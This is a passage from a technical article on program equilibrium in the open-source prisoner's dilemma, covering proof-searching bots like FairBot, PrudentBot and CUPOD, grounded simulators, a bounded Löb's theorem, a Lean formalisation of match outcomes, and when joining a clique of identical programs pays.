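The same thing happens to every modal agent that defects against DefectBot. Its moves against DefectBot must eventually settle on D, say from height *n* onwards. Suppose WaitFairBot has a delay *K* greater than *n*. Up to height *K*, WaitFairBot has defected at every height, like DefectBot. The agent's move at any height depends only on what happened at lower heights, so at height *K* it plays D, as it would against DefectBot. WaitFairBot requires cooperation at that height, so it defects at every later height. The agent meets only defection, so it keeps defecting too.

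CooperateBot gets 3 from every WaitFairBot, whatever the delay, because it cooperates without needing a proof. But it gets 0 against DefectBot. An unexploitable program has to defect against DefectBot, so every unexploitable modal agent gets only 1 from some WaitFairBot that would have cooperated with CooperateBot.

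## Proof searchers against simulators

FairBot and the grounded simulator both cooperate with programs whose text differs from their own. But if the two defected against each other, Alice and Bob would still have to agree beforehand on which kind of program to submit. In 2022, Oesterheld found that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded simulator all cooperate with one another, and that every pair is in equilibrium. The result requires 0 < ε ≤ 2/3 and a small change to PrudentBot.

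### FairBot and the grounded simulator

Suppose Alice submits FairBot and Bob submits the grounded simulator. Bob's program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise runs Alice's program and copies its move. Alice's program searches for a proof that Bob's program cooperates whatever random numbers it draws, and never runs Bob's program.

Let *A* be the statement "Alice's program cooperates with Bob's", and let *B* be "Bob's program cooperates with Alice's, whatever random numbers it draws". Oesterheld's proof has five steps:

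1. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of *B*, so PA proves □*B* → *A*.
2. Bob's program either cooperates outright or copies Alice's. If Alice's program cooperates, Bob's therefore cooperates in both cases, so PA proves *A* → *B*.
3. Together, these give □*B* → *B*.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *B*.
5. Alice's program finds the proof and cooperates, and Bob's program cooperates too.

Oesterheld explains that playing against the grounded simulator is essentially like playing against a copy. When FairBot meets its exact copy, *A* and *B* are the same statement. Against the simulator they are different statements, but each implies the other. Step 2 shows that *A* implies *B*. *B* implies *A* because if Bob's program cooperates on every random sequence, it cooperates on those where it copies what Alice's program does, so Alice's program must cooperate.

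The height table gives the same outcome. FairBot's move at each height depends on the rows above, and the simulator's move then depends on FairBot's move in the same row.

| Height | □*B* | FairBot | Grounded simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | C | C |
| 1 | true | C | C |

As Oesterheld points out, a proof in PA can handle the simulator's random bits with just two cases. If ε is 1/128, the simulator returns C when the first seven bits are all zero and copies FairBot otherwise. It would be harder to prove in PA that two grounded simulators halt with probability 1, but none of the results here depend on that.

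Bob's program calls Alice's at most once, so the match has no long chain of simulations. Reducing ε to one in a million would make a match between two grounded simulators very slow but would hardly affect this one.

Neither player gains by switching programs if ε is at most 2/3. Bob can't get more than 3 because FairBot is unexploitable, and Alice can't because no program averages more than 3 against the simulator at those values of ε. If ε were 0.8, FairBot and the simulator would still cooperate, but Alice could raise her average to 3.4 by switching to DefectBot.

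### CIMCIC and the grounded simulator

CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Against the grounded simulator, that implication is step 2 of the proof above and follows directly from the simulator's code, so CIMCIC can prove it without Löb's theorem. CIMCIC then cooperates, and the simulator copies its move.

When CIMCIC plays its exact copy, both sides of the implication are the same statement, so the proof is trivial. Against the simulator, the two sides differ, but the proof is still short, so CIMCIC should need a smaller budget than FairBot to cooperate with the simulator. Oesterheld doesn't calculate either budget.

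When Oesterheld explained this match to Filan, Filan wondered whether CIMCIC also needed to prove the reverse, that the simulator's cooperation implies its own. It doesn't, because the simulator copies CIMCIC's move once CIMCIC has cooperated. They also considered a program that searches only for a proof of the reverse implication, and agreed that nobody would want to submit it. Such a program would cooperate with DefectBot and get 0, because PA can prove "if my opponent cooperates, I cooperate" when the "if" part is false.

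### MirrorBot

Step 2 holds for any ε, including zero, so the same proof shows that FairBot and MirrorBot cooperate. Oesterheld's paper doesn't cover this pairing. MirrorBot runs FairBot, FairBot finds its proof and returns C, and MirrorBot copies the move. The match ends because only one of the programs simulates the other. FairBot reads MirrorBot's code without running it, and a FairBot with a proof budget always halts.

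CIMCIC also cooperates with MirrorBot, since the implication it has to prove is again immediate. Oesterheld's general theorem excludes ε = 0 because the theorem also covers a simulator playing its own copy, and two MirrorBots playing each other never halt.

CUPOD cooperates unless it proves that its opponent defects, and the outcome depends on which simulator it plays. MirrorBot defects if CUPOD defects, so MirrorBot would defect if CUPOD found a proof that it does. By Löb's theorem, a CUPOD with a large proof-search budget finds such a proof, and both programs defect.

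The grounded simulator always has some chance of cooperating outright, so PA can't prove that it defects for every random draw. CUPOD therefore cooperates, the simulator copies it, and the outcome is (C,C). Adding even a one-in-a-billion chance of outright cooperation to MirrorBot raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 3. These results follow from the definitions. But the pair is not in equilibrium, because Bob could replace his simulator with a FairBot that has the same budget as CUPOD and get a payoff of 4.

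### Simulators with a time limit

The simulators above wait for FairBot to finish its search, however long it takes. BudgetBot, the time-limited MirrorBot in *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, runs its simulation for at most one second and defects if it hasn't finished.

FairBot's brute-force search takes far longer than that. An alphabet of 50 symbols gives about 10^34 texts of 20 symbols. A computer that checked a billion per second would need about 300 million billion years to check them all, and any useful proof would be much longer than 20 symbols.

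BudgetBot therefore runs out of time and defects. FairBot is trying to prove that BudgetBot cooperates, which is false, so it finds no proof and eventually defects too. Step 2 of the earlier proof fails here. FairBot's cooperation no longer guarantees the simulator's, because FairBot might cooperate too late.

A grounded simulator with the same limit would still cooperate outright with probability ε. FairBot would defect against it and average a payoff of 1 + 3ε, while the simulator would average 1 − ε.

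If the limit is in seconds, the outcome may depend on the computer's speed, which can't be derived in PA from the programs' code. A limit on the number of computation steps avoids this. A commenter on the post suggests giving each program an allowance of steps that it can share with the simulations it starts. If the allowance is large enough for FairBot's entire search, step 2 holds again and both programs cooperate.

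A simulator could also cooperate when its time runs out. Against a slow FairBot, this leads to (C,C). FairBot returns D only after it has checked every text within its budget, which takes much longer than the simulator's limit. When the simulator's time runs out, FairBot has therefore either returned C or is still searching, and the simulator cooperates in both cases. FairBot can prove this, so it cooperates too. Unlike BudgetBot, this version gets 0 against an opponent that waits until the time runs out and then defects.

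A FairBot that tried the right proof first, as Critch and colleagues suggest, could return C soon enough for BudgetBot to copy it. In this match, the proof would also have to show that the search ends within BudgetBot's limit.

A program can't store the right proof for every opponent, because the details of the proof depend on the opponent's code. Critch and colleagues expect real programs to use heuristics to guide their proof searches. They note a trade-off between a program's speed and the variety of opponents it can handle. They conjecture that two FairBots written in a language designed for formal proofs, such as HOL or Coq, could cooperate on an ordinary computer, but they leave this as an open problem.

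Oesterheld argued that simulating an opponent takes less computation than proving things about it. Critch and colleagues reply that proofs can be more efficient if the search prioritizes statements that break the loop of programs reasoning about each other. The advantage is greatest when ε is small and two grounded simulators need many calls.

Filan suggested combining the methods in a program that first looks for a proof and simulates its opponent only if it finds none. One such program cooperates if it proves that its opponent cooperates, and otherwise acts as a grounded simulator. By the same argument from Löb's theorem, it cooperates with FairBot, the grounded simulator and a copy of itself. It can also cooperate with opponents whose cooperation is too hard to prove. Like the grounded simulator, it cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε. It saves time only if its proof search is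 fast.

### PrudentBot's tolerance

PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent defects against DefectBot. The grounded simulator cooperates with DefectBot with probability ε, because it sometimes cooperates outright to keep its simulations from running for ever. The original PrudentBot therefore defects against it.

Oesterheld solves this by giving PrudentBot a tolerance, written θ:

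```
PrudentBot (opponent), with tolerance θ:
    if PA proves run(opponent, me) = C
    and PA+1 proves that run(opponent, DefectBot) = D
            with probability at least θ:
        return C
    return D
```

Setting θ = 1 gives the original PrudentBot. Setting θ = 0 makes the second condition trivial, which leaves only FairBot's test. PrudentBot is unexploitable at every value of θ because its first condition does not depend on θ.

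The grounded simulator defects against DefectBot with probability 1 − ε. If θ is at most 1 − ε, the second condition is true, and PA can prove it by counting. When ε is 1/128, for example, 127 of the 128 seven-bit sequences lead to defection. PrudentBot needs PA+1 to prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, but PA is enough here because neither the simulator nor DefectBot searches for proofs. Only FairBot's test remains, and the outcome is (C,C).

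If θ is greater than 1 − ε, the second condition is false, so PrudentBot can't prove it and defects. The simulator then copies this defection unless it cooperates outright. With ε = 0.1, a small difference in θ has a large effect:

| θ | Outcome, with PrudentBot's action first | PrudentBot's average | Simulator's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | (C,C) | 3 | 3 |
| 0.95 | (D,D) with probability 0.9, (D,C) with probability 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.9 |

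Oesterheld's paper is inconsistent about the boundary case, where θ is exactly 1 − ε. PrudentBot defects according to the proposition but cooperates according to its proof. The proof is correct, because PrudentBot requires a probability of at least θ, which the simulator meets exactly at θ = 0.9. This case also counts as cooperation under the paper's main theorem.

PrudentBot's author must choose θ without knowing the simulator's ε. With the payoffs used here, θ = 1/3 is the best choice against grounded simulators. If ε is at most 2/3, PrudentBot cooperates and gets 3, while defecting would give it 1 + 3ε, which is at most 3. If ε is above 2/3, PrudentBot defects and averages more than 3. It still defects against CooperateBot and gets 4, because CooperateBot never defects against DefectBot and so fails the test for any θ above zero.

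The value of θ doesn't affect PrudentBot's matches with FairBot, CIMCIC or other PrudentBots. These programs always defect against DefectBot, so they pass the test even at θ = 1. MirrorBot also passes because it copies DefectBot's defection, so it cooperates with PrudentBot at every θ.

### TitForTatBot

TitForTatBot runs its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move. If FairBot's budget is large enough, it cooperates with CooperateBot, so TitForTatBot cooperates with FairBot.

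FairBot doesn't need Löb's theorem to prove that TitForTatBot will cooperate with it. PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates, and therefore that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. Since TitForTatBot copies that move, PA also proves that TitForTatBot cooperates with FairBot. The proof doesn't depend on what FairBot does against TitForTatBot, so it isn't circular. Duclaux and colleagues proved in Lean that the outcome is (C,C), and that the same is true for CIMCIC and CUPOD. EBot and DBot run FairBot against DefectBot instead, so their matches with FairBot are harder to settle once proofs have a length limit.

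FairBot and TitForTatBot are not in equilibrium, because Alice could switch from FairBot to OBot, which exploits TitForTatBot.

PrudentBot and TitForTatBot defect against each other. TitForTatBot runs PrudentBot against CooperateBot, finds that PrudentBot defects, and defects too. Since TitForTatBot doesn't cooperate, PrudentBot can't prove that it does, and so defects. Each player gets 1 point, whereas FairBot and TitForTatBot get 3 each when they play each other. PrudentBot misses out on mutual cooperation because it defects against CooperateBot to gain an extra point. Duclaux and colleagues find the same outcome for a PrudentBot with limited proof length.

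The next table gives the proof searcher's action first. Its entries hold for large budgets, simulators without time limits, ε > 0, and 0 < θ ≤ 1 − ε.

| | MirrorBot | Grounded simulator | TitForTatBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot | (C,C) | (C,C) | (C,C) |
| CIMCIC | (C,C) | (C,C) | (C,C) |
| PrudentBot | (C,C) | (C,C) | (D,D) |
| CUPOD | (D,D) | (C,C) | (C,C) |

### When CooperateBot may be part of a test

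PrudentBot's result against TitForTatBot is relevant to whether a program should exploit CooperateBot. Oesterheld told Filan that the answer is less clear than it seems, because a player might submit CooperateBot as part of a larger strategy.

Suppose Bob prepares a list of programs and chooses one at random. The first is CooperateBot. The second is TitForTatBot, which tests how its opponent treats CooperateBot. Each later program tests how its opponent treats the program before it on the list. If Alice's program meets CooperateBot, it may be in the real match or in a test that TitForTatBot is running.

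Suppose the list has ten equally likely programs. FairBot cooperates with all of them and gets 3 each time. PrudentBot gets 4 from CooperateBot but fails TitForTatBot's test, so both defect. It therefore fails the next program's test too, and so on down the list. It gets 1 from each of the other nine programs and averages 1.3, while Bob averages 0.9. The averages are the same when PrudentBot defects against a grounded simulator with ε = 0.1, which also cooperates unconditionally one time in ten.

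No program on Bob's list tests how Alice's program treats the tenth and last one. Alice could therefore cooperate with the first nine and defect against the tenth, for an average payoff of 3.1. Bob could prevent this with an endless list on which each program is less likely than the one before.

Oesterheld doubted that many people would submit such a list to a real tournament. He guessed that perhaps 30% of the entries would not work properly, and thought it would usually be worthwhile to exploit programs that cooperate unconditionally. He would be more cautious if he knew that the opponent's author had published research on program equilibrium.

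## What limits on proof length change

On a real computer, a proof searcher has to stop at its budget *k* and take its default action if it has found no suitable proof. If the proof it needs is simply too long, a larger budget solves the problem. But sometimes the proof has to show that another search with the same budget failed. Raising the budget then makes that search bigger too, so it may not help.

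### Budgets that are too small

In the example from Critch and colleagues, a CUPOD with a proof-length limit of ten symbols can't prove that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates by default and gets 0. With a limit of a billion symbols, it finds the proof, defects and gets 1.

A FairBot with a tiny budget is still safe from exploitation, but it loses the benefits of cooperation. Two FairBots with budgets of ten symbols defect against each other and get 1 each.

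Duclaux and colleagues separate outcomes that hold at every budget, such as FairBot's defection against DefectBot, from those that hold only above some threshold, such as its cooperation with CooperateBot. Peano Arithmetic (PA) has a single proof, of some fixed length *N*, that CooperateBot cooperates with FairBot whatever FairBot's budget is. Applying this proof to a particular budget *k* requires writing down *k*, which takes only about log *k* symbols (a trillion has 13 digits). The proof therefore fits within the budget once *k* is somewhat larger than *N*. Duclaux and colleagues use Gödel's completeness theorem to show that the general proof exists, but the theorem doesn't give the proof's length, so the threshold is unknown.

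### Löb's theorem with a budget

A proof that two FairBots cooperate would make them cooperate, and by Löb's theorem this implies that such a proof exists, so they do cooperate. The original theorem doesn't bound the length of that proof. Critch (2016) proved a version that does, and *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (Critch 2019) presents it with a criterion for cooperation between different programs.

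Let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*, such as "FairBot with budget *k* cooperates with its copy". Let *f*(*k*) be a limit on proof length that increases with *k* and eventually exceeds some fixed multiple of log *k*. Suppose PA proves the following for every *k* above some number:

if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) symbols, then *p*(*k*) is true.

Then PA has a single general proof that *p*(*k*) holds for every *k* above some threshold. As with CooperateBot, the proof for a particular *k* is only about log *k* symbols longer than the general one, so it fits within the budget for large *k*.

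For two FairBots, *f*(*k*) is *k*. If a proof of at most *k* symbols shows that they cooperate, each program finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds. For two CIMCICs, Critch and colleagues set *f*(*k*) to half of *k*. CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's, and deriving this from a proof of mutual cooperation takes a few extra lines. If those lines take *c* symbols, they fit into the unused half of the *k* symbols whenever *k* is at least 2*c*. The same choice works for FairBot against CIMCIC. With *p*(*k*) as a statement about defection, the theorem also shows that two CUPODs defect against each other.

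The proof of Löb's theorem uses the fact that PA can check its own proofs. When proof length is limited, the length of that check matters. Critch and colleagues assume that a proof of ℓ symbols can be checked by another proof at most a fixed multiple of ℓ long. Duclaux and colleagues instead prove a weaker limit for their own system, a polynomial of degree 16 in ℓ. The weaker limit is enough because the argument only checks proofs whose length is some power of log *k*, and *k* eventually outgrows any such power.

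That may take a very large *k*. For example, *k* doesn't exceed the sixteenth power of its number of binary digits until it has about 110 of them, or is roughly 10^33. FairBot may need a much smaller proof-length limit, since the polynomial is only an upper bound and the shortest proofs may be much shorter. Nobody has calculated the real threshold. Critch and colleagues list as an open problem how to extend the Haskell program for unlimited proof searchers so that it also calculates the proof length each search needs.

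### Unequal programs and unequal budgets

Alice and Bob probably won't choose the same budget. Suppose Alice's FairBot has a budget of one million symbols, and Bob's budget is a random number with two million digits. Bob's code contains that number, so the statement that Bob's program cooperates is too long for Alice's program to write down. A proof is at least as long as the statement it proves, so Alice's search fails and her program defects. Bob's program then can't prove that Alice's cooperates, so it defects too.

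Critch avoids this by letting the limit depend on the opponent. The program searches proofs of up to *k* + *G*(ℓ) symbols, where ℓ is the length of the opponent's code and *G* is an increasing function. A program is *G*-fair if PA proves that it cooperates whenever there is a proof within this limit that its opponent cooperates with it. Critch proves that, for a suitable *G*, any two *G*-fair programs cooperate, even if the programs and their values of *k* are different, as long as both values are above some threshold.

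Critch and colleagues emphasise that for FairBot to cooperate, its opponent must cooperate in a way that FairBot can verify within its proof length limit. If the opponent's code is too tangled for FairBot to find the proof, FairBot defects, and an opponent that cooperates gets 0.

### Proving that a search failed

You can prove that a search succeeded by giving the proof it found and checking each line. Proving that it failed requires ruling out every text of at most *k* symbols. PA can always do this by checking them all, but that proof is far longer than *k*. A shorter proof may exist, but for some programs no proof that the search failed can fit within *k*.

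Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot:

```
AntiBot (opponent), with proof budget k:
    if a proof of at most k symbols shows that run(me, me) = D:
        return C
    return D
```

Consider AntiBot against its own copy.

1. If the search succeeded, AntiBot would return C. But it would have found a proof that it returns D, and a sound system can't prove something false. The search therefore fails, whatever the budget.
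2. Because the search fails, AntiBot returns D. The statement "AntiBot defects against its copy" is therefore true, but it has no proof of at most *k* symbols.
3. A proof that the search failed would also show that AntiBot reaches its last line and returns D. If this whole argument fitted within *k* symbols, it would be exactly the proof that AntiBot was looking for, and the search would have succeeded.

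Unlike Gödel's unprovable sentence, AntiBot's defection does have a proof in PA, just not one within *k* symbols.

### The length of consistency proofs

AntiBot is artificial, but ordinary matches can require the same kind of proof. Showing that FairBot defects against DefectBot depends on PA's consistency, as it does with unlimited proofs. If PA had a proof of *k* symbols that DefectBot cooperates, a few more lines would extend it to a proof of a contradiction. Proving that FairBot's search fails is therefore almost the same as proving that PA has no proof of a contradiction that is about *k* symbols long.

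Let Con(*n*) be the statement that no PA proof of at most *n* symbols reaches a contradiction. By Gödel's second theorem, PA can't prove that Con(*n*) holds for every *n*, but it can prove Con(*n*) for any particular *n*, because there are only finitely many texts to check. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews known results on the length of these proofs. In 1979 Harvey Friedman proved that the shortest proof of Con(*n*) has at least *n*^ε symbols, for some fixed ε above zero (unrelated to the grounded simulator's ε). He also asked whether a proof of length polynomial in *n* exists, and one does. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) gives the same lower and upper limits for PA and credits the upper one to Pudlák.

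*On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that the polynomial proof avoids listing all the texts by using a partial definition of truth, which PA can express even though it can't define truth for all statements. Roughly, PA shows that every line of a short proof is true, so no line can be a contradiction. The paper also derives Gödel's second theorem from Friedman's lower limit. If PA could prove Con(*n*) for all *n* at once, it could prove each particular case in about log *n* symbols, which for large *n* is shorter than Friedman's limit allows.

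Whether two programs cooperate can depend on where the true length lies between these limits. Suppose the lower limit were the square root of *n* and the upper limit were *n*². When *n* is a million, the shortest proof would have between a thousand and a trillion symbols, so the limits would not settle whether a budget of about a million is enough. Pudlák mentions a better lower limit, a multiple of *n*/log² *n*, for systems with a rule that makes it easier to refer to objects whose existence has already been proved, but that limit still allows a proof of *n* symbols.

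Duclaux and colleagues know of no answer to this question. They use it to define a "floor", an open cell in the table of pairings whose outcome depends on whether a search finds a proof of a certain true statement within its budget. Showing that the search succeeds would also show that PA can prove Con(*n*) in about *n* symbols.

The answer might even depend on how proofs are written. Pudlák notes that converting a proof from one standard format to another changes its length at most polynomially. A change of that size doesn't affect whether a polynomial-length proof exists, but it could determine whether a proof fits within about *n* symbols.

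### FairBot against DBot and EBot

DBot and EBot both defect against an opponent that cooperates with DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot at every budget, so DBot cooperates with FairBot. EBot also cooperates with FairBot once FairBot's budget is large enough for it to cooperate with CooperateBot.

Only FairBot's action is in doubt. To cooperate with DBot, FairBot must prove that DBot cooperates, which means proving that FairBot itself defects against DefectBot. This proof can be at most *k* symbols long, but it must show that FairBot's own search for a proof of at most *k* symbols fails. EBot also checks how FairBot treats CooperateBot, but that part is easy to prove.

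| Match | If the proof doesn't fit | If the proof fits |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DBot | (D,C), payoffs 4 and 0 | (C,C), payoffs 3 and 3 |
| FairBot against EBot | (D,C), payoffs 4 and 0 | (C,C), payoffs 3 and 3 |

FairBot scores higher if it fails to find the proof. Neither a larger proof budget nor a stronger proof system solves this problem, because each also enlarges the search that FairBot has to reason about.

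With no limit on proof length, the height table determines EBot's action. At each height, that action depends on what FairBot does against DefectBot and CooperateBot at the same height.

| Height | FairBot against DefectBot | FairBot against CooperateBot | EBot | PA proves EBot cooperates | FairBot against EBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | C | C | D | true | C |
| 1 | D | C | C | false | D |
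| 2 | D | C | C | false | D |

The outcome is (D,C), so the unlimited FairBot exploits EBot. The calculation for DBot is the same without the CooperateBot column. Both results follow from the definitions and match the case in which the proof doesn't fit, but they don't settle the question for limited programs. The unlimited FairBot would need a proof in PA of PA's own consistency, which is impossible. A FairBot with a budget needs only a proof of Con(*n*) for one value of *n*. PA can prove this, though the proof may be too long for the budget.

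CUPOD's matches with DBot and EBot are settled, and both end in (C,C) for large budgets. CUPOD defects against DefectBot because it finds a proof that DefectBot defects. CUPOD therefore passes the test that DBot and EBot use, and they cooperate with it. CUPOD then can't prove that they defect, so it cooperates by default. This argument doesn't require a proof that a search failed.

### CUPOD against CIMCIC

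Critch and colleagues left this match as an open problem in 2022. They ruled out (D,C) because CUPOD never exploits its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues proved that each of the other three outcomes corresponds to a particular combination of successful and failed searches. In the table, CUPOD's action and payoff come first.

| CIMCIC proves that its cooperation implies CUPOD's | CUPOD proves that CIMCIC defects | Outcome | Payoffs |
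|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | (C,C) | 3, 3 |
| No | Yes | (D,D) | 1, 1 |
| No | No | (C,D) | 0, 4 |

The two searches can't both succeed, because CIMCIC would then cooperate after CUPOD had proved that CIMCIC defects. Showing that either search succeeds would answer the question about consistency proofs, so the outcome of the match remains open.

Mutual defection (D,D) is possible only if the shortest proof that CIMCIC defects uses almost all of the *k* symbols allowed. Suppose CUPOD finds a proof that CIMCIC defects. A few more lines turn this into a proof that CIMCIC's cooperation implies CUPOD's, since the "if" part is false. If the longer proof also fitted within *k* symbols, CIMCIC would find it and cooperate, which contradicts what CUPOD proved.

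The height table gives the third outcome, in which CIMCIC exploits CUPOD:

| Height | PA proves CIMCIC defects | PA proves CIMCIC's cooperation implies CUPOD's | CUPOD | CIMCIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | D | C |
| 1 | false | false | C | D |
| 2 | false | false | C | D |

### The Lean formalisation

Duclaux and colleagues developed about 159,000 lines of Lean code over about two months. They designed the definitions and the theorem statements, while AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. Lean checks the proofs, so to trust the results, a reader only needs to check the ten definitions the proofs rest on. About 96,000 lines prove that PA can check its own proofs using proofs of limited length, which Critch and colleagues had assumed.

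An earlier Lean project covered the programs of Barasz and colleagues, but with no limit on proof length.

DIMCID, a program described by Critch and colleagues, defects if it proves that its own cooperation implies its opponent's defection. Once its budget is large, it defects against every opponent. If PA proves that DIMCID defects, PA also proves that if DIMCID cooperates, its opponent defects, because the "if" part is false. DIMCID finds that proof and defects, so Löb's theorem applies whatever the opponent does. The work also corrects an error by Critch and colleagues, who give DIMCID's match with CooperateBot as an easy exercise with the answer (C,C). The same result settles DIMCID's match with FairBot, another open problem from 2022, as (D,D).

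The main table covers twelve programs, all with the same budget: CooperateBot, DefectBot, the four probe simulators, FairBot, CUPOD, CIMCIC, DIMDID, CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot. DIMDID is CIMCIC with the two actions swapped, so it defects if it proves that its own defection implies its opponent's. CupodTrollBot cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is an exact copy of CUPOD, and DupocTrollBot does the same for FairBot. The twelve programs form 78 pairs, counting each program's match with its own copy. Duclaux and colleagues settled 69 of these pairs and left 9 open.

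| Open pair | If the proofs don't fit | Other possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DBot | (D,C) | (C,C) |
| FairBot against EBot | (D,C) | (C,C) |
| FairBot against CupodTrollBot | (D,C) | (C,C) |
| FairBot against DIMDID | (D,C) | (C,C) or (D,D) |
| CIMCIC against DBot | (D,C) | (C,C) |
| CIMCIC against EBot | (D,C) | (C,C) |
| CIMCIC against CupodTrollBot | (D,C) | (C,C) |
| CIMCIC against DupocTrollBot | (D,C) | (C,C) |
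| CUPOD against CIMCIC | (C,D) | (C,C) or (D,D) |

The alternatives for CIMCIC's first four matches in this table follow from the definitions, since its opponent cooperates in each whether or not CIMCIC finds its proof. The outcomes for FairBot against DIMDID come from swapping C and D in the match between CUPOD and CIMCIC.

Duclaux and colleagues report the outcomes in the middle column unless they say otherwise, but none of their theorems assumes that the proofs don't fit within the length limit. They also repeat their population analysis using the alternative outcomes.

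CupodTrollBot shows how a small design choice can create an open cell. FairBot's text differs from CUPOD's, but CupodTrollBot searches for a proof that the two are identical and cooperates because the search fails. FairBot then has to prove that this search fails. The definitions imply that if CupodTrollBot compared the texts directly, as a clique program does, FairBot could prove in a few lines that CupodTrollBot cooperates, and the outcome would be (C,C) for large budgets.

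The twelve programs don't include a clique program or a simulator that uses random numbers. The Lean results therefore don't cover any match with the clique program or the grounded simulator.

### PrudentBot with a budget

PrudentBot is also not among the twelve, and Duclaux and colleagues give its results separately. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version with limited proof length exists. The Lean version cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it and a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot, each at most *k* symbols long.

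The proof about DefectBot causes the difficulty. FairBot, CIMCIC and PrudentBot all defect against DefectBot because a search fails, so PrudentBot has to prove that failure within its own budget. PrudentBot has six open cells, shown here with its action first:

| Opponent | If the proofs don't fit | If the proofs fit |
|---|---|---|
| FairBot | (D,D) | (C,C) |
| CIMCIC | (D,D) | (C,C) |
| PrudentBot | (D,D) | (C,C) |
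| EBot | (D,C) | (C,C) |
| CUPOD | (D,C) | (D,D) |
| DIMDID | (D,C) | (D,D) |

If the proofs don't fit within the length limit, two PrudentBots get 1 each, the same as two DefectBots. Against CooperateBot and DBot, PrudentBot gets 4 at every limit, because both cooperate with DefectBot and PrudentBot therefore defects against them.

These results qualify Oesterheld's finding that FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded simulator all cooperate with one another, because his proofs assume no limit on proof length. He says this matters little for most of the programs but more for PrudentBot, and refers to the open problem about a version of PrudentBot with limited proof length.

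The four programs form ten pairs, including each program with its own copy. The outcomes of the six pairs without PrudentBot stay the same for large budgets. Critch and colleagues proved this for the three pairs made up of FairBot and CIMCIC. The bounded form of Löb's theorem gives the same result when either of them plays the grounded simulator, and two grounded simulators don't use proofs at all. With a suitable tolerance, the outcome of PrudentBot's match with the grounded simulator also stays the same, because the simulator doesn't search for proofs and PrudentBot has no failed search to reason about. Only PrudentBot's matches with FairBot, CIMCIC and its own copy remain in doubt.

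The doubt arises partly because all the programs in the Lean version use the same proof system. Barasz and colleagues' original PrudentBot uses the stronger system PA+1 for its test against DefectBot, and a PrudentBot with a budget could do the same. PA+1 can prove, with a single proof covering every budget, that a FairBot using PA defects against DefectBot. Applying that proof to a particular *k* adds only about log *k* symbols, so it fits easily within the budget when *k* is large. PA can also prove that PrudentBot will find this proof. The rest of the argument needs only successful searches, so the bounded form of Löb's theorem gives (C,C). The same reasoning works when this PrudentBot plays CIMCIC or a copy of itself. These results follow from the definitions and Critch's theorem, though Duclaux and colleagues don't consider such a program.

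PrudentBot could also use PA for both tests, with a much larger budget for the one about DefectBot. Pudlák's upper limit implies that a proof of length polynomial in *k* is enough to show that a search of *k* symbols in PA fails. PA can prove this in general, so the opponent can verify with a short proof that PrudentBot's test will succeed, and (C,C) follows as before. If the polynomial were *k*², a budget of a million symbols for the other test would require about a trillion for the one about DefectBot.

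At least for these three pairs, the two designs support Barasz and colleagues' 2014 remark that their theorems would hold for limited programs "with the right parameters". Neither design helps if the opponent searches in a much stronger proof system than PrudentBot does. Pudlák conjectures that a theory sufficiently weaker than another has no polynomial-length proofs of the stronger theory's finite consistency statements. If he is right, PrudentBot's second budget would have to grow faster than any polynomial in its opponent's budget.

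## Choosing a program from the payoffs

The next table turns the outcomes for the clique program, FairBot and the grounded simulator into payoffs. Each number is the average payoff of the program on the left against the program at the top, assuming that all clique programs share one text, FairBot has a large budget and ε = 0.1.

| | Clique program | FairBot | Grounded simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
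| Clique program | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Grounded simulator | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

FairBot scores 0.1 more than the grounded simulator against the clique program and the same in every other column. Choosing between the clique program and the other two is harder, because the better choice depends on how many opponents will submit the clique's exact text.

### Which pairs are in equilibrium

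FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and the grounded simulator all cooperate with one another, so each player gets 3. If ε is at most 2/3, no program averages more than 3 against any of the four. Oesterheld therefore concluded that every pair of them forms an equilibrium.

A clique program and a FairBot get 1 each when they play each other. They are not in equilibrium, because either author could get 3 by switching to the other's program. If both switched at once, they would only swap programs and get 1 each again. The clique program and the grounded simulator are not in equilibrium either. The clique program's author could go from 1.3 to 3 by switching to FairBot, and the simulator's author could go from 0.9 to 3 by copying the clique program's text.

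There is also an equilibrium in which both players toss a fair coin to choose between the clique program and FairBot. Each then averages 2. Any other program gets at most 1 against the clique program and at most 3 against FairBot, so it can't average more than 2. This equilibrium is unstable, because if one player becomes slightly more likely to choose one of the two programs, the other does best by always choosing that same program.

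### When joining a clique pays

Suppose programs meet at random in a large population, where a share *x* belongs to one clique and the rest are FairBots. A clique member gets 3 from other members and 1 from FairBots, for an average of 1 + 2*x*. A FairBot gets 1 from clique members and 3 from other FairBots, for an average of 3 − 2*x*. Joining the clique therefore gives a higher average payoff than being a FairBot only if the clique makes up more than half of the population. At 40%, a clique member averages 1.8 and a FairBot 2.2.

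Against grounded simulators with ε = 0.1, a smaller clique is enough. A clique member averages 1.3 + 1.7*x* and a simulator 3 − 2.1*x*, so the clique does better when it makes up more than about 45% of the population. This threshold falls from 49.5% at ε = 0.01 to about 17% at ε = 0.5, because simulators with a higher ε cooperate more often with programs that defect.

The same calculation applies to a single match if *x* is the probability that the opponent has submitted the clique's text. A player who expects the clique's text with 40% probability and FairBot with 60% probability should submit FairBot.

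Rival cliques make joining one less attractive. Suppose half of the population are FairBots and the other half belong to ten cliques of 5% each. A clique member gets 3 against its own clique and 1 against everyone else, for an average of 1.1. A FairBot gets 3 against other FairBots and 1 against clique members, for an average of 2. If all ten cliques used the same program text, their members would also average 2. If they all switched to FairBot, everyone would get 3.

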